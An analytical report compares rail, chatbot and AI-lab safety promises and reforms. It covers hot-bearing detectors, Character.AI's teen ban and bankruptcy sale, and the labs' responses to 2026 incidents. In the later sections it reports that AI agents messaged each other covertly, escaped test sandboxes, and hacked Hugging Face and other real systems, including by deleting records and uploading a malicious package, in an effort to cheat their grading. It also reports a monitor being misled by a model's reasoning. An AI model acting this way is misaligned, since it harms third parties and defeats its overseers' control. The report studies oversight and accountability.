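The United States had 1,049 derailments in 2022, the year before the accident, according to TribLive. The Association of American Railroads (AAR) says in its 2026 fact sheet that accident and derailment rates "remain near historic lows". It adds that, based on preliminary federal figures for the first 11 months of 2025, train accident and employee injury rates were heading for record or near-record lows.

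This is good news about railways in general, but it is almost no evidence about the promises. If "a handful" of derailments a year means five, detectors that prevented all of them would have cut the 2022 total from 1,049 to 1,044, or by less than half of 1%. Ordinary changes in the number of broken rails or badly set points would hide a difference that small. AAR also reports fewer accidents caused by human error and by track faults, but neither category includes failed bearings.

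Hot bearings cause too few derailments for such a short period to show much about whether the new detectors work. At five a year, three years would bring 15 on average. Even if the detectors had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance of seeing 12 or fewer, a fall of at least a fifth.

If the rates "remain" near historic lows, they were already low when Norfolk Southern's detectors were too far apart to prevent the derailment. BP also had an excellent drilling record in the Gulf before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. AAR says that 99.9% of hazardous shipments arrive safely, but that can be true in a year when one of the other shipments exposes a town to burning vinyl chloride.

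### What the regulator did in the meantime

When the train derailed, there were no federal rules on hot bearing detectors. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railway safety, responded on 3 March 2023 with *Safety Advisory 2023-01*, on how railways should use and maintain the detectors. It had seen a series of accidents that it suspected were caused by burnt bearings. After another suspected case on 10 May at New Castle, Pennsylvania, the FRA added to its advice in a supplement.

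The New Castle derailment happened only two months after the railways made their promises, so it would be unfair to count it against them. But it does show the limits of an advisory. The FRA could publish one within a month of East Palestine because an advisory only recommends, and a railway can ignore it without breaking any rule. Power plants in Texas received similarly non-binding advice about cold weather after 2011, and many did not prepare.

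Binding rules also need inspectors. In autumn 2026 Senators Jim Justice, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill to raise the pay of federal railway inspectors. Justice's office says they earn a full pay level less than federal accident investigators in comparable jobs, which makes it hard to recruit and keep them (News and Sentinel, *Bipartisan rail safety bill must not be ignored*, 2026). The bill is modest, but Levine and colleagues found that random inspections in California reduced injuries, so better-staffed inspections could do more than another set of promises. Peters did not run for re-election, so the bill is about to lose one of its two sponsors.

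### The Railway Safety Act

Senators from both parties introduced the Railway Safety Act within weeks of the derailment. Its Republican sponsors included J.D. Vance of Ohio, now the vice president. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 10 May 2023, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*. The New Castle accident occurred the same day.

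The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Senators introduced a third version in February 2026. Railway Supply's *Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026) lists its main requirements as trackside detectors, a crew of at least two on each train, and stricter standards for more kinds of hazardous cargo. The bill would also improve inspections and give more support to local emergency services, according to Gilsdorf, Yeung and Geurtsen-Shoemate in *Congress reintroduces bipartisan Railway Safety Act of 2026*. That support matters because the NTSB found that East Palestine's volunteer firefighters lacked adequate training for such an emergency.

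The requirement for detectors would turn the railways' main promise into a legal duty, which should not burden them much if they have kept it. But a second crew member costs a railway money on every trip, and crew size was not among the safety issues that the NTSB listed when it announced its findings. Including crew size probably won the bill some support among the unions and lost it some elsewhere. Progressive Railroading's *Free market coalition authors letter against Railway Safety Act* reports on one group of opponents.

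The threat of regulation may well have prompted the railways' promises, which came days after the FRA's advisory, with a bill already before the Senate. It is less clear that the promises killed the bill by making it seem unnecessary. The *News and Sentinel*, a West Virginia newspaper, comes close to saying so when it complains that politicians did nothing while the industry made worthless assurances. The promises may have made the bill seem less urgent, but the committee approved it two months after AAR announced them.

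By 2026 the bill had powerful supporters but still had not passed. After President Trump backed it in May, the House transport committee voted 55 to 11 to add it to the much larger BUILD America 250 Act, according to the train drivers' union BLET. That act would authorise $580 billion over five years for roads, railways and public transport (outlined in NACo, 2026). Attaching a small bill to one that Congress must eventually pass normally helps it get through, but the small bill then can't pass until the large one does, and the full House never voted on the BUILD Act.

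In July the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach the rail measure to a temporary extension of the existing transport law if the full bill was not ready. *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language* (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026) reports that Shelley Moore Capito, the Republican who chaired one of the committees responsible, was leaning against the idea. In September Congress extended the existing law until 11 December 2026. In *Looking at the Midterm Elections Through a Transportation Lens*, Jeans-Gail (2026) expects another short extension after that.

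The task will then almost certainly fall to the Congress that meets in January 2027, where the Railway Safety Act will have to start again, with mixed prospects. Maria Cantwell, one of its two lead sponsors, will probably chair the Senate's commerce committee, but Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate. In the House, Rick Larsen, who is likely to chair the transport committee, wants to begin with the BUILD Act, which already contains the rail provisions. But at least three of the six members who proposed adding them are leaving the committee, and some campaigners want Larsen to abandon the whole bill. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) objects to the bill's approach to transport spending, not to its rail provisions.

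## AI chatbots after the deaths of young users

Character.AI, a chatbot company, restricted its service after families sued it. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, whereas the railways that made promises after East Palestine are still in business. Its case therefore also shows what happens to a safety promise when the company that made it fails.

Character.AI's users create and talk to AI characters, such as video game heroes and imitations of celebrities. The company marketed the service as safe for anyone aged 13 or over, according to Futurism's *Billion Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that several families have sued, saying their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service.

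OpenAI faces a similar claim over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that the chatbot acted as an enabler, according to *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, a news report shared on a security forum. It is very hard to establish how much a chatbot contributed to any one death.

### Who moved first

The main events came in this order:

- October 2024: Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, accusing it of negligence.
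- During 2025: The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began asking seven chatbot providers how they protect children. They included OpenAI, Meta and Google, according to Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) in *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*.
- September 2025: After Raine's death, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to identify teenagers automatically. It also launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to their child's, as Biometric Update's *ChatGPT launches parental controls* describes.
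- 29 October 2025: Character.AI said that by 25 November it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots.
- 8 January 2026: The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character.AI and its founders.
- April and June 2026: Families in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued OpenAI after a school shooting. They were followed by Florida's attorney general, who alleged that the company knowingly released an unsafe product. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT for Teens tackles risky chats and homework shortcuts* reports both cases.
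- 18 August 2026: OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, which it describes in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). It switches users over automatically if it estimates that they are under 18.

State legislatures have also passed laws, such as California's SB 243, that impose safety duties on companies that run companion chatbots.

Character.AI announced its ban a year after Garcia sued. The decision followed many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) makes the same connection.

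The company gave a different reason. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes it as saying that its measures were in many ways "more conservative than our peers" but "the right thing to do". OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* that teenagers gain a lot from AI and need protections designed for their stage of life.

Both companies may well have been sincere, but the dates suggest that without the lawsuits they would have acted later, if at all. The dates can't show whether the companies most feared damages, new laws or bad publicity, since a lawsuit over a child's death brings the risk of all three.

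Legal pressure explains the timing of Character.AI's ban better than its severity. About a tenth of the company's 21 million US accounts belonged to users registered as minors, and the true share was probably higher, because children often lie about their age online. Barring them from the main product was a sacrifice the company's rivals had not made.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, found that some users felt that age limits took away something that helped them cope. They wanted narrower restrictions and time to adjust, but did not object to all safeguards.

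### Whether the safeguards work

A test done before OpenAI introduced parental controls provides a rough baseline. Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and put 1,200 prompts to ChatGPT. They judged more than half of the answers dangerous, according to FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds*.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) used AI to write and refine test prompts in seven risk areas. People then typed the prompts into ChatGPT from a child's account while the researchers watched the linked parent's inbox.

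ChatGPT gave few inappropriate answers, and fewer than older models had. But it also refused some harmless homework questions, such as ones about anatomy. The parent received no alerts about privacy, fraud, hate speech or malware, and only occasional alerts about physical harm, pornography and health.

Not all of the missing alerts break a promise by OpenAI. In *Our approach to age prediction*, the company says only that it notifies parents about signs of acute distress, so a parent should not expect an email about malware. The inconsistent alerts about physical harm are more worrying, though that category may cover much besides self-harm. FOSI's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* also found gaps using a simulated teenager's account, including delays before the controls took effect.

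Figueira and colleagues tested whether five chatbots enforced their own age limits. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all had policies against use by children under 13, although Gemini allowed it with a parent's consent. The researchers ran 1,050 experiments in which the user revealed their age, either directly ("I am 9 years old") or through hints such as a favourite cartoon. They then asked the chatbot to estimate the user's age and checked whether it blocked the user.

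When users stated their age, the chatbots estimated it correctly 93–99% of the time, but none of them blocked any children. The conversations averaged fewer than five exchanges, so a slower check might have caught some of the children who only hinted at their age, but short conversations hardly excuse ignoring a user who says they are nine.

Federal law may give companies a reason not to find out whether a user is a child, because knowing can bring extra duties. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a parent's consent before a company collects a young child's data, but for services not aimed at children, this applies only if the company has "actual knowledge" that the user is a child. Figueira and colleagues want the government to clarify how the rule applies to chatbots. Some state laws already treat wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge.

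The largest recent test is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Twelve clinicians helped design it and wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers in difficulty. An AI model played the teenager in 32,555 conversations with 18 AI models. In about half of these conversations, the tested model was also told that the user was a teenager and that it should put safety first. These instructions were based on OpenAI's published principles for under-18s.

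Each scenario had several versions. For example, if the chatbot suggested telling a parent, the teenager might agree in one version and refuse in another. The table shows how often the models failed some of the study's 22 criteria.

| Criterion | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Avoiding emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Keeping romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
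| Refusing to help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

A model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of about nine versions of that scenario, so these figures do not mean that 43% of conversations went badly. An AI model scored the replies, and its agreement with clinicians about their quality was only moderate.

A paragraph of instructions is among the least expensive precautions a company can take. The instructions worked well where they named a behaviour to avoid, but they made no difference when the teenager only hinted at suicide, because the model first had to recognise the hint. Without the instructions, failures on mental health diagnosis and substance misuse rose by about 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back against a refusal.

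Failure rates varied more between companies than between the two sets of conditions. Without the instructions, they ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The worst model with the instructions still failed three times as often as the best one without them. Parents can't easily see these differences, so, as with airlines, being safer may attract few customers to a chatbot company.

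Mock and colleagues tested the underlying models without the age prediction, parental controls and other filters that a company may add, so their results can't show whether ChatGPT for Teens works. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that the product's age prediction and automated protections still have limits.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Character.AI's ban on minors, the most drastic of the measures. The ban can only work as well as the company's age checks, and the day after the announcement, Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would do them.

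### What bankruptcy did to the promises

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) cites high costs, possible liabilities from lawsuits and dealings with regulators.

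The lawsuits that had pushed Character.AI to protect minors may therefore have helped cause its failure. The families will also get less from those lawsuits if the company cannot pay, because, as in the chemical plant example, a company cannot lose more than it owns. The winning bids total a little over $52 million, and the company also owes money to others.

Bankruptcy also weakened Character.AI's promises about privacy. The company's policy stated, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). Some of its chatbots made broader promises. One told a user that it would not share anything from their conversation without permission, according to a Justice Department filing (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). Yet the company put its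 platform and users' chats up for sale, including some chats about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts.

A healthy company would be reluctant to do this because customers would leave. Reputation protects users least when a company is selling its whole business, because it has few future customers to worry about and its creditors want the highest price.

The first agreed buyer was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. The company was registered in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that Character.AI's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. Under the terms at that point, the buyer would not have had to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

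### What the states secured

State attorneys general intervened two days after the bankruptcy filing. They told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy expert, and the court ordered that one be appointed. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) names the expert as Lucy Thompson, whose job is to advise the court on how a sale would affect users' privacy.

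The states lost several other arguments. In early November, Rijo's *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules* (2026) reported that the judge was set to overrule their objections to the bidding rules. The draft sale contract then left out all nine conditions they had set, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). By late November, 42 attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, were asking the court to reject the proposed terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations. The judge still approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder, after Character.AI revealed that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was backing the bidder.

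Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The states seem to have got much of what they wanted on the children's data. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer. The states had been demanding almost exactly that a week earlier, though the company did not credit them.

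The exclusion may have gaps. The states also wanted to protect chats that adults had written as minors, which the announcement does not mention. Someone who was 17 when the ban began would be an adult by now. Children who gave a false age may not count as minors. Adults' chats will move with the platform, which the company says is necessary for users to keep their accounts and histories.

Under the states' argument, a company's voluntary promise can become legally binding. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said selling data Character.AI had promised not to sell would break federal and state law. But companies choose the wording of their promises. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called Character.AI's privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought parts of it suggested that the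 company could sell at least some chats. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built its models and whether the company had any right to the data used to build them.

Character.AI's ban on under-18s is easier to undo than a state law. The company says the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but that commitment is new, and the buyer barely existed a month ago. Unless the court or a law requires the ban, the new owner could let teenagers sign up and chat again. The states told the court that any new owner must have the safeguards that companion-chatbot laws require, and those laws will apply to whoever runs the platform. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026.

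## What AI developers changed after their models broke into outside systems in 2026

Character.AI took a year after the first lawsuit to ban minors. OpenAI and Anthropic moved much faster in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused some of their work and announced reforms within about five weeks of disclosing the break-ins. Later that year, both agreed to let outside researchers work inside their companies.

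The break-ins happened while the companies were testing how well their models could hack. Developers run these tests to find out how dangerous a model is, so they leave out some of the safeguards included in the version customers use. The models worked as agents, using software tools to pursue a task for hours without a person directing each step. They were supposed to attack practice targets in a test environment sealed off from the internet.

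### The victim went public first

In May, agents that OpenAI was training found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, although OpenAI had tried to prevent both. An internal team saw signs of this late that month, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded a shared piece of software and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were. Their staff closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the software, and the tests resumed.

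The agents were online again by 8 July. From 11 July they broke into dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later it announced that its models were responsible.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the right answer, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the marking software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

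At OpenAI, a warning failed to pass between teams in the same company, rather than between companies as happened before Three Mile Island, so the company should be able to fix the problem without help from its industry.

OpenAI's first announcement left a lot unexplained. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second".

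The full report came out on 26 August, five weeks after the announcement. OpenAI admits in its summary that it missed the signs in May, which a company concerned only with its image would have left out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and the research group Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour the same day. OpenAI may have been more frank because it knew that outsiders would also publish.

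### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts, records of what a model wrote and did during a test. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins and encouraged other developers to check their own records. It disclosed a fourth break-in in September.

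An outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude, Anthropic's model, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic describes what four versions of Claude then did:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
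- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The July search missed the January break-in. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents, so preparing for the outside review helped expose the case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

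Anthropic says it had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, which helps explain how a break-in could go unnoticed for seven months. The four incidents took place in seven test runs. A company that reviews a random tenth of its transcripts has about a 52% chance of including at least one of those seven, and its reviewers must still recognise the incident when they read it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, adding stronger signs that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames the open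 connection as well as Claude's biased reasoning and recklessness, which are much harder to fix.

On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Other AI companies have also disclosed incidents, and Anthropic has used some of those incidents to design new tests.

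OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly open about what they found, but their routine checks had not stopped any of these break-ins. OpenAI's alarm went off only after the victim had gone public. Anthropic searched its records because a competitor had disclosed a problem, and it found the January case because outsiders were about to look. The incidents are therefore better evidence that the two companies will admit to a break-in than that they will notice one. They also can't show whether other developers found something similar and kept quiet.

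### What the companies changed

Both companies already had safeguards that might have helped. OpenAI used automated monitors on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests in which the break-in happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap, mainly in tests run by outside partners. Like some of the Californian firms that random inspections improved, both companies seem to have overlooked precautions they could easily afford.

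The table shows the main changes AI developers had announced by the end of August. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | More strictly separated test environments, with extra barriers to the internet | Stronger isolation for its riskiest internal hacking tests |
| Monitoring | Automated checks of written reasoning whenever its strongest models use tools in training or tests | Software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person |
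| Access | Tighter control of model weights | Fewer accounts with standing access to weights, mostly a result of work begun in April |
| Outside testers | | Safety conditions for anyone testing unreleased models with reduced safeguards |
| Pace | Paused some training; its largest planned run still on hold | Paused hacking tests and its riskiest training tasks, some of which remained paused |

OpenAI also changed its rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a test. When the most severe alerts go off, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change best addresses what went wrong in May, because it doesn't depend on a busy team deciding that an odd observation is worth reporting.

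OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and it may not catch a different kind of incident as early.

Anthropic's new blocking software reliably caught the behaviour when the company replayed it. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the systems as simulated. OpenAI's monitors also read models' reasoning, so they could have the same weakness.

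Anthropic's conditions for outside testers address several of the mistakes. Testers should check before every test that the environment is sealed, and confirm that each task can be solved, since agents tend to look elsewhere for an answer when a task is impossible. They should also tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Anthropic can pressure testers because they need its permission to use unreleased models, much as chemical manufacturers could pressure their distributors.

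Anthropic and OpenAI are also changing how they train models. Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, can teach it to cheat if a task is badly designed. To test how much this matters, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model was willing to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's released models did not misbehave to the same degree. OpenAI now rewards models for stopping or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible.

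Newer models seem to behave better, though still not well. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

Some of the improvements would probably have happened anyway. In April, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks and froze changes to them for about a month. Before the summer, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The incidents cannot have caused these steps, and the steps did not prevent the incidents from going unnoticed.

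The pauses are the best evidence that the companies took the incidents seriously, because delay is expensive. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and says this caused significant costs and delays. But each company decides when to start again, and a competitor that never paused will have gained on it by then. Anthropic says that slowing the whole field would require companies and governments to coordinate.

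### Researchers inside the companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators often tested a model only when it was finished and about to be released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development and was mainly caused by a model that was never meant for release.

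In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reports that a team from METR had started to receive this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices.

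A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms. The table compares them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
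|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Began in October | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Publication | Publishes its findings | Two public reports | A public report, covering released models only |
| Company's control | No veto; can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls into them | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Sees the report in advance and can request redactions of non-public information |

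METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which may be the one that was on hold in August. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for the company's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomes the programme, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to start it, but says it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

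Transluce faces a serious restriction on what it can publish. It may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it found another internal model behaving like the one that attacked Hugging Face, the public would not learn of it from Transluce's report. The full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them.

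Limits on evaluators' contact with staff may matter just as much. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

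Apollo's team also cannot publish what it learns from those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. If the team had been there in late May and someone had mentioned that agents were leaving one another messages, it would have needed OpenAI's confirmation or other proof before making that public. The team can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so readers would know that information was missing.

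OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though the details are not settled.

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they leave the company considerable power to decide what counts as sensitive. They still improve on the arrangement for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, under which the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the new terms, METR can publish a finding unless part of it falls into one of the agreed categories.

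Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to have it.

Money is another possible source of influence. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is not taking payment for its work at OpenAI either. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, even though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering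 with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). With that much money involved, Accenture might hesitate to publish something that would embarrass its client, just as an offshore safety auditor paid by the operator might.

### What outsiders have checked so far

Most of the evidence about the reforms comes from the companies. Outsiders have examined the incidents more closely than the reforms. METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models behaved in the Hugging Face incident, and METR agreed to spend at least eight weeks on Anthropic's four cases, with permission to question employees about confidential matters.

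METR, an outside group, also tested OpenAI's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that the exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July, not the changes then in progress. The exercise therefore shows that OpenAI had good reason to improve its monitoring, but not whether the improvements worked. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitors, which could help show whether they did.

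| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Company's account and its own retests |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Company's account |
| Anthropic's blocking software and stronger isolation | Company's account and its own retests of the software |
| Anthropic's conditions for outside testers | Company's account; the testers could confirm it |
| Evaluators inside both companies | Confirmed by the evaluators, who have published some of their terms |

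The use of evaluators is the easiest reform to verify because the evaluators can give their own account of it. METR also seems willing to publish findings that make a company uncomfortable. In November it reported on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development. NPR says the report raised concerns about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and led to calls for new regulation. However, METR did not test the security reforms in that report.

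It is too early to judge the reforms by the number of incidents. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026), a mid-October report from a French technology site, says that cases of agents acting outside their instructions had been recurring every week or two since late August. A rise in reports can mean that people are looking harder, as with pilots' reports to NASA. Disclosure dates can also mislead. Anthropic disclosed its fourth break-in in September, after announcing its reforms, but the break-in had happened in January.

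## Pledges and laws for AI developers since the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own reforms after the break-ins because no federal law specified what they had to change. Since then, President Trump has obtained safety promises from six companies, and members of Congress have published rival bills that would replace such promises with legal duties. Three states and the European Union already have laws for frontier developers. Of the state laws, only California's was in force that summer, and it may not have required the companies to report the break-ins.

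### Promises made before the break-ins

In 2023 leading AI developers promised the Biden administration that they would test their models before release, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul they agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks. The administration wanted to make the industry more accountable but also relied on voluntary measures, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.

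Promises to test models did not prevent the break-ins, which happened during tests. A company can keep such a promise and still run the tests carelessly.

Companies can also withdraw their pledges. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safety measures fell too far behind its models, even if its competitors carried on. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. The Next Web reports that critics cited the decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, but an agreement between the leading developers could reduce that loss.

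It is also hard to tell whether companies keep the promises they haven't withdrawn. In September 2026 the campaign group ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers have much insight into whether AI companies follow their own commitments.

### The White House accord

Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump has told federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

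*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the accord's four commitments. They had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force had adopted its charter only in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The table combines the commitments with the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

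| Commitment | What the companies must do, and when |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire one by 31 December |
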